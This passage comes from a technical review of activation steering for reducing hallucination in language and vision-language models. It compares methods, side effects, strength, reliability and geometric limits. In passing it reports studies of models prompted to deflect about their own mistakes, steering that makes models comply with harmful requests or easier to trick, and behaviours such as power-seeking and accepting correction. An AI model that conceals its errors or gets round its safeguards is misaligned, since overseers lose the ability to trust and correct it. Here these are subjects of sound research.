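MESA then takes the main direction in which the original and altered activations differ at each layer. It doesn't use the network after that. When the model writes captions, MESA adds the same vectors every time, so it is still linear steering.

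A rough calculation can separate the effect of caption length from steering's other effects, assuming that invented objects appear at a constant rate along a caption. If a share S of unsteered captions contains an invented object, and steering multiplies average length by r, length alone would change the share to 1 − (1 − S)^r. The table applies this to Zhang and colleagues' results and to those of SSL, a sparse-autoencoder method from *Steering LVLMs via Sparse Autoencoder for Hallucination Mitigation* (Hua, He and colleagues, 2025).

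| Method and model | Average length | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_S expected from length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| VTI, LLaVA-1.5 | 98.7 → 80.3 | 48.8% → 40.7% | 42.0% |
| Nullu, LLaVA-1.5 | 98.7 → 97.8 | 48.8% → 44.8% | 48.5% |
| MESA, LLaVA-1.5 | 98.7 → 93.5 | 48.8% → 31.0% | 47.0% |
| MESA, Qwen-VL | 82.4 → 83.7 | 38.7% → 29.0% | 39.2% |
| SSL, LLaVA-1.5 | 83.0 → 82.3 | 49.4% → 41.1% | 49.2% |
| SSL, InstructBLIP | 92.1 → 102.6 | 45.4% → 38.5% | 49.1% |

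Fixed steering vectors can reduce invented objects without just making the model write less. Shorter captions explain less than two points of MESA's 18-point improvement, and SSL reduced invented objects in InstructBLIP even though its captions grew longer. However, shorter captions could account for nearly seven points of VTI's eight-point improvement on LLaVA-1.5, and possibly all eight, because errors cluster near the end of captions.

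MESA's recall fell slightly on LLaVA-1.5, from 77.7% to 75.8%, and didn't change on Qwen-VL. Increasing the strength from 1.4 to 1.6 significantly lowered recall, so MESA also has a limit beyond which the model leaves out real objects. It is less clear why the method works. Training on the first goal alone lowered CHAIR_S only to 46.4%, while training on the second alone lowered it further, to 41.6%. This is odd because the second goal doesn't involve hallucination and just trains the network to make only small changes.

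### Errors that people miss

Some false descriptions are harder to spot than others. In *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations*, Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave volunteers 15 seconds to find the wrong word in a short description of an image. Everyone noticed when a description wrongly called a sky "cloudless", but only 20% noticed a false claim that a boat was made of wood. The researchers fitted one direction for obvious errors and another for hard-to-spot ones, then removed each from the activations of three models while the models judged whether descriptions matched their images.

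Removing either direction reduced both kinds of error, but it reduced the matching kind more. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, for example, removing the direction for obvious errors cut the hallucination rate by 32% on obvious errors and 25% on elusive ones. A vector fitted on invented objects, as in Activation Steering Decoding, may therefore be less effective against elusive errors, which users are least likely to catch.

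## What else does steering change?

Later layers use the whole edited activation, so a vector meant to reduce hallucination can also change a model's fluency, knowledge, political views and how readily it refuses requests. For example, ITI made LLaMA-7B worse at predicting ordinary text, and some steering methods for image-captioning models shortened the captions. These side effects usually grow with the strength of the edit. A vector that reduces hallucination on average can also increase it in some answers.

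### Strength and its cost

As steering strength increases, the target behaviour usually becomes more common at first. Then the text starts to repeat itself or drift off topic, and scores on knowledge tests fall. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain this pattern with a simplified language model. They assume that the unsteered model has learned the next-word probabilities in its training data perfectly, and that the steering vector is a difference of means.

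For each token z, let M(z) be its average log-probability in contexts that show the target concept, minus its average log-probability in contexts that don't. It follows from their assumptions that steering at strength α changes the probability of z after a context c to

p_α(z | c) = p(z | c) e^(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′ | c) e^(αM(z′))

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A token's probability rises as long as its M is higher than the average M of the tokens the steered model is likely to write. That average increases with α, so most of the tokens that rise later fall again. Only the tokens with the highest M keep rising.

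In the following invented example, a vector favours caution, and an answer can start with one of three words.

| Strength α | "It" (M = 0) | "Probably" (M = 1) | "Unsure" (M = 2) | Rise in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 25% | 5% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 56% | 33% | 11% | 0.05 |
| 1 | 40% | 39% | 21% | 0.21 |
| 2 | 13% | 35% | 52% | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 8% | 91% | 3.70 |

"Probably" peaks at a strength of about 1.3 and then gives way to "Unsure". The last column shows how much worse the steered model predicts text that follows the original probabilities. For small α, this cost is approximately

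ΔCE ≈ ½ α² Σ π_j Var_j(M)

where π_j is how often context j occurs and Var_j(M) is the variance of M among the words that follow it. Doubling a small strength therefore roughly quadruples the cost. The formula has no term proportional to α because the unsteered model already predicts this text as well as possible, so a small push in either direction makes it worse.

Real transformers also rescale activations before computing the final scores. At very high strengths, the vector dominates the activations, and the model gives the same next-word probabilities whatever the prompt. In all eleven language models that Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested, cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text rose as the strength moved away from zero in either direction, then levelled off. At a strength of 200, a vector for lying gave high probability to words about lying, such as "absurd", "thieves" and "truth",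 which is different from making the models tell lies.

Cross-entropy can rise even when a model becomes more truthful, because web text contains misconceptions and a model that stops repeating them predicts that text slightly less well. Cross-entropy is more useful for limiting steering strength. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest finding the highest strength at which the output is still sound, then choosing the strength below it that best produces the desired behaviour without exceeding a set rise in cross-entropy.

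### Steering compared with a prompt

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of side effects. It tests 23 methods, including fine-tuning and two kinds of prompting, on two Gemma 2 chat models in a suite called SteerScope. The targets are 500 concepts from a list of sparse-autoencoder features, so SteerScope doesn't directly test whether the methods reduce hallucination.

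SteerScope has 15 measures. One is a rating from 0 to 2 of how clearly an answer expresses the concept. Eleven cover side effects:

- relevance to the question, fluency, and strict obedience to instructions;
- knowledge, mathematics and language understanding;
- TruthfulQA, two kinds of social bias, susceptibility to harmful requests, and refusal of harmless ones.

The other three measure how well the effect carries over to other languages, how much training data a method needs, and how much the choice of examples matters.

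The strongest activation-steering methods expressed the concepts more clearly than a written prompt, but every method that did so also caused larger side effects on average. A-PSR, which learns both a direction and a varying strength, raised the rating by 1.30 points on the 9-billion-parameter model, while the eleven side-effect measures worsened by an average of 12% of their range. The researchers also recalculated the average with a million random weightings of the eleven measures. In more than 99.8% of these weightings, no method beat the prompt on both expression and side effects. That share was about 90% when the weightings concentrated on a few measures.

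Switching from English to other languages made many side effects worse. The next table shows the 2-billion-parameter model's results in English, then its average across Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The ratings run from 0 to 2, and the last column uses a score that combines all three ratings.

| Method | Gain in concept rating | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Combined gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
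| Written prompt | 0.96 → 1.03 | 0.11 → 0.20 | 0.01 → 0.02 | 100% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 → 1.34 | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.07 → 0.05 | 92% |
| Difference of means | 0.31 → 0.31 | 0.27 → 0.61 | 0.26 → 0.58 | 46% |

Steering with the difference of means expressed the concept equally well in the other languages, but it did more than twice as much damage to relevance and fluency. Measuring only the target behaviour would not have revealed this. The larger model did better with the same method, keeping 88% of the combined gain.

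In the smaller model, weak steering with some concept vectors raised MMLU scores, though the concepts were unrelated to what MMLU tests. Reversing the vectors removed the gains or turned them into losses. A small gain on a truthfulness benchmark is therefore not good evidence that a vector represents truthfulness.

Both models date from 2024, and the researchers edited only layer 20 for most methods. A better choice of layer might narrow the gap with prompting. Still, the result agrees with the early test of ITI, in which a few example answers in the prompt worked better than steering.

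### Side effects of reducing hallucination

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) steer models against hallucination and check how this affects bias, refusal, reasoning, moral judgement, political views and social behaviours such as flattery. They distinguish intrinsic hallucination, which conflicts with a supplied text, from extrinsic hallucination, which is an unsupported claim about the world.

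They tested five simple steering methods on three models and summarised each result with two numbers. If y is the original score on a test and y′ is the steered score, both between 0 and 1, then

effectiveness = average of (y′ − y) / (1 − y), over the target tests

entanglement = √(average of (y′ − y)²), over all other tests

For example, raising the share of answers without hallucination from 60% to 70% closes a quarter of the gap to a perfect score, so effectiveness is 25%. The table shows effectiveness divided by entanglement for hallucination. A negative number means steering made hallucination worse on average.

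| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| PCA: add a principal component at one layer | −0.79 | 1.76 | 0.58 |
| LAT: add principal components across layers | −0.31 | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| DIM: remove a difference of means | −0.66 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| ACE: set that component to a typical level | −0.96 | 0.33 | 1.20 |

In 13 of the 15 combinations of method and model, the typical change in other measures was larger than the improvement in hallucination, even though the effectiveness formula magnifies improvements. Four of the five methods made Gemma hallucinate more. Steering barely changed extrinsic hallucination in Gemma or Qwen, but CAA and PCA raised Llama's accuracy roughly 50% above its starting level.

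Steering seems to increase hallucination much more easily than it reduces it. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) lists hallucination among the behaviours that steering amplifies most readily, with a 60-point increase in its score. This makes sense, because a model needs no extra knowledge to invent an answer.

When steering reduced hallucination, the side effects were usually small, with some serious exceptions. Steering against intrinsic hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Across the models, hallucination steering produced shifts of up to 28% to the left and 25% to the right. Reasoning scores hardly changed in any model, so testing only reasoning would not have revealed these shifts.

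Steering that reduces one kind of hallucination can also increase the other. When Siu and colleagues steered Llama against extrinsic hallucination, PCA reduced intrinsic hallucination too, while CAA increased it. A vector that helps a model answer from memory may therefore make it less faithful to a document.

The standard setting discards any edit that changes next-word probabilities too much on ordinary prompts. Dropping this filter made steering against hallucination more effective but often more than doubled entanglement. Steering only when a prompt resembled the target cases gave a better overall balance between effectiveness and entanglement. But even with this restriction, steering against intrinsic hallucination made Llama more biased and more likely to comply with harmful requests.

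### Answers that move the wrong way

Steering can improve results on average but still fail on many individual questions. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) applied CAA to 40 multiple-choice datasets, mostly about personality and attitudes. For each question, they measured how the gap between the scores of the two answers changed with steering strength. On several datasets, the vector pushed the model towards the wrong option for almost half of the questions. Some vectors also worked much better when the desired answer was "A" rather than "B", or "Yes" rather than "No", even though the researchers had balanced the labels when fitting them.

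*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun et al., 2025) found the same problem on 36 of these behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering shifted the model the wrong way on about a third of all questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. It was more reliable when the activation differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups of activations overlapped little along the steering vector. Researchers can check both conditions before steering.

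A fixed vector can have opposite effects on different questions because the layers above it are nonlinear. For a small edit, the change in an answer's score is roughly α(v · g), where g is the direction in which that score rises fastest from the current activation. Since g varies between questions, the same v can raise the score on one and lower it on another. Bigelow and colleagues' model of a uniform shift in log-odds can therefore describe the average well but be wrong about particular questions. In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) concludes that a single direction is often too simple to approximate how a model represents a behaviour.

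Increasing the strength of a steering vector is a poor remedy when steering doesn't work. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) found that vectors at ordinary strengths had little effect on about a quarter of prompts. A multiplier of 8 shifted the output for nearly all of these prompts, but often made the text incoherent or irrelevant.

Results may not carry over to other models either. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested DoLa, which adjusts token probabilities rather than activations, on ten models. On one multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, DoLa raised accuracy from 26% to 32% in the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, made no difference in Llama 3 8B, and lowered accuracy from 44% to 39% in Qwen 2 72B. On another version, converting DoLa's scores into proper probabilities removed about half of the published gain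 for LLaMA.

### Is it the direction or the disturbance?

Any large enough change to a model's activations will alter its answers, so researchers who credit an effect to a "truthfulness direction" have to show that other directions don't produce it too. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) examines how to make that comparison, using a CAA vector meant to stop Qwen3-14B from agreeing with users' mistakes.

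They first scaled every direction to have the same overall impact. Two vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts, so they matched the directions by KL divergence, which measures how far steering moves the next-word probabilities. They set each direction's strength on neutral prompts, without looking at its effect on the target behaviour. They then compared the CAA vector with three sets of 320 control directions. The CAA vector raised the score for the desired answer by 4.23.

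| Control directions | Effect at the 95th percentile | Controls that beat the CAA vector | Controls closely aligned with it (cosine of at least 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 | 0% |
| Random, within the eight main directions of variation | 3.84 | 0 | 8% |
| Refitted after swapping random pairs of examples | 4.12 | 4 | 25% |

The CAA vector improved the score more than any random direction did, and reversing it lowered the score by 3.90, so its effect did not come only from disturbing the model. But the random directions produced 26.5% of its effect on average, and control directions with a cosine of only about 0.3 to the CAA vector produced 73%. The experiment therefore shows that the vector points in a useful general direction, but not that it is the only direction for resisting mistakes.

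The last row of the table is harder to interpret because many of the control vectors still pointed largely the same way as the original CAA vector. The controls were refitted after swapping the two members of random pairs, which is meant to destroy the link between the labels and the direction. All four controls that beat the CAA vector had cosine similarities above 0.8 with it. Partly because of this overlap, the CAA vector failed the comparison at the strict threshold the researchers had set in advance.

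In a simpler test, the researchers checked whether the vector made models more accurate or just more argumentative. They wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one in which the user states a wrong answer and one in which the user is right. They scored Qwen and a DeepSeek model in two ways each. With the vector, all four scores improved when the user was wrong, but three fell when the user was right. This test would also be useful for CAA's hallucination vector, where the same doubt applies.

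In free-text answers, three human raters found that steering made DeepSeek state the correct fact 17 percentage points more often when the user was wrong, and no less often when the user was right. Qwen improved by less than 2 points, which could be chance, although it had done better on one of the automatic scores. On a separate set of 1,024 factual claims, steering did not reliably improve forced-choice accuracy in any of three models.

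### Tests for a claim of reduced hallucination

Steering experiments need more than one random direction as a control. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random direction changed the outcome by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at another. In several conditions of *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* (2026), a chest X-ray study, 20 random vectors produced shifts in the diagnostic score that overlapped with those from the chosen vector. By contrast, Itai and colleagues' fitted abstention vector clearly outperformed its random controls.

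Steering methods that vary their strength need a stricter control. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) found that random directions rarely steered well at a fixed strength but could do so when the strength was learned for each context. The learned strength, rather than the direction, may therefore account for most of the effect. A fair control would learn the strength for random directions in the same way.

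Researchers should test the steered model on unrelated tasks that cover free text, knowledge, bias and refusals, and on questions that the model answered correctly before steering. These tests should use the same steering strength that produced the reported reduction in hallucination. Otherwise, a researcher could report the corrections from one strength and the harmless side effects from a weaker one.

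Researchers should then repeat these checks with different kinds of prompts. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) steered models to stop refusing harmless requests. The models mostly kept their general abilities and still refused openly harmful requests, but they became easier to trick with adversarial prompts. To run an equivalent test for hallucination, researchers would choose the vector and its strength first, then add a persona, a false premise or a misleading document to the prompts.

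A comparison of error rates should use the same coverage, meaning the share of questions the model answers. When Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma towards low confidence, it answered only about a third of the questions. The fair comparison is with the unsteered model answering only the third of questions on which it is most confident. If the unsteered model is at least as accurate, a confidence threshold would work at least as well as steering, without editing any activations.

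## Why might one direction be too few, and what must a better method handle?

Researchers who propose alternatives to linear steering usually argue that a fixed, straight push doesn't match the way a model represents truth. They may mean any of three things:

- Truth occupies several clusters. True answers to different kinds of question lie in different parts of activation space, so moving from false to true takes a different vector in each part.
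- The space is curved. The activations that a model normally produces lie on a curved surface, and a straight push leaves it.
- The effect of an edit is nonlinear. Doubling an edit doesn't double its effect, and two edits together don't produce the sum of their separate effects.

Each claim can be true without the others, and each calls for a different remedy. If there are several clusters, the method must pick the right vector for the current activation, but each edit can still follow a straight line. If the surface is curved, the edit must follow a curved path, even if there is only one cluster to reach. Nonlinear effects can occur even in a flat space, and they mean that tests of weak or separate edits don't predict what a strong or combined edit will do.

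### Crossed clusters

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and the first is 1 for an affirmative statement ("Paris is in France") and −1 for a negated one ("Paris is not in Australia"). True statements lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and false ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero, and adding it to an activation changes nothing. A linear probe has an AUC of 0.5 along every direction.

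An engineer who looked only at affirmative statements would choose the vector (0, 2), or (0, −2) if they looked only at negated ones.

| Cluster | Before | After adding (0, 2) | After adding (0, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, affirmative | (1, 1) | (1, 3) | (1, −1) |
| True, negated | (−1, −1) | (−1, 1) | (−1, −3) |
| False, affirmative | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | (1, −3) |
| False, negated | (−1, 1) | (−1, 3) | (−1, −1) |

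Each vector repairs one false cluster, but it also moves one true cluster to where a false one was and pushes the other two clusters out of the normal range.

Using both vectors at once doesn't help, because they cancel. More fixed directions don't help either. With fixed coefficients, they always add up to a single vector u:

h′ = h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₖvₖ = h + u

Adding u moves the false cluster at (1, −1) to a true cluster only if u is (0, 2) or (−2, 0). For the false cluster at (−1, 1), u must be (0, −2) or (2, 0), so no single vector works for both. Removing a direction fails too. For example, removing the component along (1, −1) leaves the true clusters in place but moves both false ones to (0, 0), halfway between the true ones.

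Steering works in this example if the coefficient depends on the activation. If the activation is (x, y), adding (x − y) times (0, 1) gives (x, x), which corrects both false clusters and leaves the true ones in place. The example therefore needs only one direction, with varying strength and sign, and no curved path. However, the second number then always equals the first, so the edit destroys anything else the second number encoded.

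Something close to this arrangement occurs in real models. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B to tell true from false statements about cities. In layers 4 to 10, a probe fitted on affirmative statements had an AUC of about 0 on negated ones, so it ranked nearly all the false negated statements above the true ones. At layer 7, a direction that flips with negation explained about 38% of the variance related to truth, and a direction that doesn't flip explained about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about a third, and after that the flipping direction faded. An engineer may therefore be able to avoid the problem for negation by choosing a later layer.

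Real clusters also rarely cancel exactly, because in a space with thousands of dimensions the true and false clusters will almost always differ a little along some further coordinate. Suppose the true clusters have 0.1 there and the false ones have 0. If activations vary very little along that coordinate, a probe can separate true from false perfectly, and the difference of means is (0, 0, 0.1). Adding it moves the false cluster at (1, −1, 0) to (1, −1, 0.1). The probe now classifies that cluster as true, although it is still 2 units from the nearest true one. This could produce the perfect detection and failed control that Galeone and colleagues found.

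If crossed clusters were the main obstacle, a nonlinear probe should detect errors much better than a linear one. When Roy and colleagues replaced their linear probes with a small network of 128 hidden units, AUC rose by only 0.5–1.2%. This is evidence against strong crossing in their TriviaQA data, but not very strong evidence, because each probe trained on only about 400 of the 500 questions per model. They had reduced each activation to between 97 and 184 numbers, and 400 examples is few for finding a nonlinear pattern among that many.

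### Do truth directions transfer?

A milder version of the cluster claim is that each kind of question has its own truth direction. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes on seven datasets to predict whether a model's own answers were right. In Qwen2.5-7B, probes transferred among TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, which all test general knowledge, but transferred poorly to and from biology questions and mathematics problems. For each dataset, the best weighted combination the researchers found of the other six directions did worse than the dataset's own probe.

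"Orthogonal" is an overstatement. Most pairs of directions had a cosine below 0.5, but two random directions in Qwen's 3,584-dimensional space would usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, so even a cosine of 0.3 would indicate much more alignment than chance. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi et al., 2026) found weaker alignment between directions for school science, exam-style biology and TruthfulQA. All the cosines were below 0.15 in two small models, though a third showed partial alignment.

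Two probes can have a low cosine similarity and still make nearly the same predictions, because activations vary a lot along a few directions and hardly at all along most. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by giving more weight to the directions along which activations vary most. The corrected similarity predicted how well probes transferred between datasets with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine.

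In Llama-3.3-70B, truth probes transferred well among statements about definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics. They did little better than chance when the model had changed its answer to agree with the user, or when the prompt told it to pretend to be dishonest. But a single probe trained on all of these cases worked on all of them. Poor transfer therefore doesn't prove that there is no shared truth direction, since training on one domain may fail to find it.

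However, the shared direction worked poorly for steering. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured the ratio of the right answer's probability to that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Directions specific to one domain raised this ratio by about 5% on average, while the shared direction lowered it by about 7%. Neither had much effect on questions where the model initially gave the wrong answer a higher probability. The directions that helped made the wrong answer less likely but did not make the right one more likely. These effects are very small and come from a single strength at a single layer, so they are weak evidence about what better-tuned steering could do. Still, they don't suggest that steering along any of these directions helps the model retrieve a fact.

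The fitted direction also depends on the form of the prompt. Poulis and colleagues fitted directions on plain statements and on the same statements preceded by the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the two sets of directions were almost at right angles in the early and middle layers. Directions fitted with different wordings of the question were closely aligned, so the presence of a request for judgement seems to matter more than its wording. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reworded statements without changing their meaning and concluded that truth representations depend on superficial resemblance to text the model has seen.

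Probes also failed on some harder statements. In the tests by Poulis and colleagues, a probe trained on single facts worked on pairs of facts, but not on statements about how many of five cities are in a given country. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82.

Most of this evidence is about reading truth from activations. Steering can still transfer a little. ITI's directions, which were fitted on TruthfulQA, brought small gains on three other datasets.

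### Is the space curved?

Suppose a model's normal activations lie on a circle of radius 1, with false answers at (0, 1) and true ones at (1, 0). The difference of means is (1, −1), and adding it to a false activation gives the true point. But adding half of it gives (0.5, 0.5), which is inside the circle, and adding double gives (2, −1), which is more than twice as far from the centre as any normal activation. Rotating the activation halfway gives (0.71, 0.71), which stays on the circle. Curvature therefore matters most when the strength is too low or too high, or when an activation doesn't start at the average false point.

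Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, tried to measure curvature in real models before proposing a nonlinear steering method. They compared the length of the geodesic, the shortest path along the surface between two points, with the length of the straight line between them. The ratio is 1 on a flat surface and 1.11 on the circle above, where the geodesic from the false point to the true one is 1.57 long and the straight line is 1.41.

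To estimate the surface, they trained several autoencoders, networks that compress each activation to a short code z and then decode it. Their ratio for two codes is

R = (geodesic distance from z₁ to z₂) / ‖z₁ − z₂‖

The ratio was computed for 500 random pairs of activations for each of four behaviours: self-awareness, wealth-seeking, power-seeking and willingness to accept correction. Many of the ratios were well above 1, and their distribution differed between behaviours.

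These ratios are poor evidence of curvature, because the two distances are in different units. The geodesic distance is the length of the path the decoded activation follows, while the straight-line distance is measured between the short codes. If a decoder only multiplied each code by 3, the surface would be flat but every ratio would be 3. Dividing by the straight-line distance between the two decoded activations would fix this. The method also lengthens paths through regions where the autoencoders disagree, so gaps in the data can raise the ratio too. The ratio did rise with curvature in synthetic data, but that doesn't show how much of a high ratio in a real model comes from curvature. None of the four behaviours is about truthfulness, and the models had at most about 4 billion parameters.

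Another of their findings does support the cluster claim. For one behaviour, they sorted the activations for undesired answers into clusters and fitted a separate steering vector to each. These vectors pointed well away from the overall one. Some of this difference would appear even if one vector suited every answer, because a cluster lies to one side of the average partly by chance. The matching desired answers will usually lie less far to that side, so each cluster's vector points partly back towards the average.

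### Does an edit have a nonlinear effect?

The clearest evidence of a nonlinear effect comes from a study of instructions, *Patches of Nonlinearity* (Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave OLMo-2, a family of open models, prompts such as an instruction to say whether an animal can fly, followed by the animal's name. They saved the activations at the last token of the instruction. Then they ran the model on the name alone after a filler token, replacing that token's activation with the saved one at either one layer or two.

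In every model and task tested, replacing activations at certain pairs of layers together improved the rank of the right answer by more than the sum of the improvements from replacing them at each layer separately. Yet a linear probe identified which task an activation came from with more than 98% accuracy. A linear probe can therefore easily read a property that the model uses nonlinearly.

The scoring method could produce some of this effect by itself. It divides one by the answer's rank, so moving from tenth place to fifth adds 0.1, while moving from fifth to first adds 0.8. But the same pattern appears in the answer's raw score, which doesn't have this problem.

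The result suggests that choosing where to steer by testing components one at a time can miss combinations that work well together. ITI, for instance, ranks each attention head by the accuracy of its own probe. But the experiment replaced whole activations and didn't involve truthfulness, so adding a truthfulness vector may have different effects.

Evidence also suggests that models respond almost linearly to small edits. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, use this to calculate edits in advance. They examined each layer's Jacobian, a matrix that shows how much a small change in each input number changes each output number. If a layer were exactly linear, its Jacobian would be the same at every activation.

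For each layer of Gemma-2-2B, the strongest directions of 50 Jacobians were compared on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. Similarity reached about 0.8 in early and late layers, even for unrelated prompts. In the middle layers, it was about 0.5 for prompts on the same topic and lower for unrelated ones. The linear approximation is therefore weakest in the middle layers, where engineers often steer. It also holds only for small changes, whereas ITI makes a large shift of 20 standard deviations.

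A linear response doesn't rule out crossed clusters either. A model could respond predictably to both steering vectors, (0, 2) and (0, −2), and the engineer would still have to choose between them for each activation.

### What a better method must handle

The weaknesses of fixed vectors suggest seven requirements for anything meant to replace them:

1. It should tell missing knowledge from stored knowledge, and not just unfamiliar names from familiar ones.
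2. It should treat different kinds of error differently, such as a failure of recall and a claim that the supplied document doesn't support.
3. It should leave correct answers alone.
4. It should keep activations near those the model normally produces, so that the text stays coherent and other abilities survive.
5. Its effect should last through a long answer without building up until the text deteriorates.
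6. It should not collapse into refusing nearly every question.
7. It should work on topics, phrasings and prompts that were not in the fitting data.

A gate must be selective to avoid spoiling correct answers. In the earlier estimate for Llama on 1,000 TriviaQA questions that it can answer, steering every response corrected 9 wrong answers and made 43 right ones wrong. To break even, correcting as many answers as it spoils, a gate would have to steer wrong answers at nearly five times the rate of right ones. Suppose the gate's scores for right and wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width, with an AUC of 0.73, the same as the best feature that Ferrando and colleagues found for predicting right answers. The gate could then break even only by steering fewer than a fifth of the wrong answers, which would correct at most one or two of the 53 errors.

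Following the curve of the surface would address the fourth requirement, because it is meant to keep edited activations in the normal range. It might also make repeated edits in a long answer less harmful, although it doesn't determine when to edit. A curved map can push different errors in different directions, but so can a set of straight vectors with a rule for choosing among them.

A curved edit cannot supply a fact the model never learned, such as a person's birthday. It can also stay on the surface of normal activations and still make the model answer "I don't know" to every question, because that reply has normal activations too. It will also shift the activations behind correct answers unless something prevents this. Finally, it may generalise worse than a single vector, because a curved map usually has more parameters to fit from the same examples, and data is scarcest for unfamiliar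 topics and phrasings.

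## How do methods with several directions or a variable strength work?

Most alternatives to a fixed vector compute part of the edit from the current activation. The simplest compute only how far to move the activation, and more complex ones also compute the direction.

### Filtering a vector or varying its coefficients

A method can fit a large space of directions and still move every activation the same way. Huang distinguishes two uses of such a space. Let B be a matrix whose columns are r directions of length one, all at right angles to each other. The matrix P = BBᵀ then keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the space they span. One kind of edit filters a fixed vector and adds

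αPv

while a state-dependent edit adds

B a(h)

where a(h) is a list of r coefficients computed from the current activation h.

Suppose B spans the first two of three coordinates and v is (2, 1, 5). Then Pv is (2, 1, 0), and every activation moves in that direction or its opposite. Letting α depend on the activation can change the distance and the sign of the move, but the move is still a multiple of (2, 1, 0). With a(h), the direction can also vary, so one activation could move by (2, 0, 0) and another by (0, −1, 0).

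*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) filters a fixed vector. The method uses examples of several concepts and averages the concepts' mean activations to get a common centre. The vector is the target concept's mean activation minus this centre. The method then finds the directions along which the target's activations spread further from the centre than a typical other concept's do, and keeps only the part of the vector that lies along those directions. When the model runs, the method adds the filtered vector at one layer, with a length proportional to the size of each token's activation.

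The filter is meant to remove information about topic and style that leaks into a steering vector. To test it, Xenos and colleagues drew about 90% of their examples from one group of topics. The cosine similarity with the topic direction was 0.85 for the unfiltered vector and 0.07 for the filtered one. REVIS, the method for vision-language models, addresses a similar problem by subtracting one unwanted direction.

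The filter has less information to use when the only two classes are true and false. Their means lie equally far from the common centre, so if both classes have equal weight, the gap between the means cancels out when the method compares the spreads of the two classes. The filter then keeps the directions along which true answers vary more than false ones, which may not be the directions that separate true from false.

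### Steering only below a threshold

ITI moved each selected head's activation by 20 standard deviations, even if it was already on the true side. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) instead check where each token's activation lies before moving it.

For honesty, they wrote 50 scenarios in which the system prompt tells the model about a mistake it made, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and a user then asks about it. One version of the prompt tells the model to report truthfully and the other tells it to deflect. They averaged the activations over each response and fitted a logistic regression, a linear probe that outputs a probability. This gives a direction v of length one and a threshold m, the position along v at which the probe assigns both classes equal probability.

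For a token at position ρ = h·v, they compare three edits:

- The fixed edit adds the same vector to every token.
- The target edit applies only if ρ < m. It adds (s − ρ)v, which moves the token to a target position s. The target is the average position of the honest examples plus a chosen number of standard deviations.
- The mirror edit also applies only if ρ < m. It adds 2α(m − ρ)v, so at α = 1 the token ends up equally far beyond the threshold.

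In the following invented example, dishonest responses average 1, honest ones average 5, and the threshold is 3.

| Position before | Fixed edit (+4) | Target edit (s = 5) | Mirror edit (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2.9 | 6.9 | 5 | 3.1 |
| 3.1 | 7.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 | 6 |

Both conditional edits leave tokens above the threshold unchanged. The target edit creates a jump at the threshold, since it moves a token at 2.9 to 5 but leaves one at 3.1 in place. The mirror edit avoids this jump, but it moves the most dishonest tokens furthest into the honest side.

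The probe learned to recognise concealment. In every honesty scenario, the model has been told what it did wrong, so the probe may not respond when a model invents a birthday without intending to deceive.

### Learning the strength from context

*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* introduces CLAS, which keeps one direction d per layer but learns how strongly to apply it to each token. The edit is

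h′ = h + (c · [h, 1]) d

where [h, 1] is the activation with a 1 appended and c is a learned "sensing vector". The last entry of c sets a baseline strength, and the other entries raise or lower it according to the activation.

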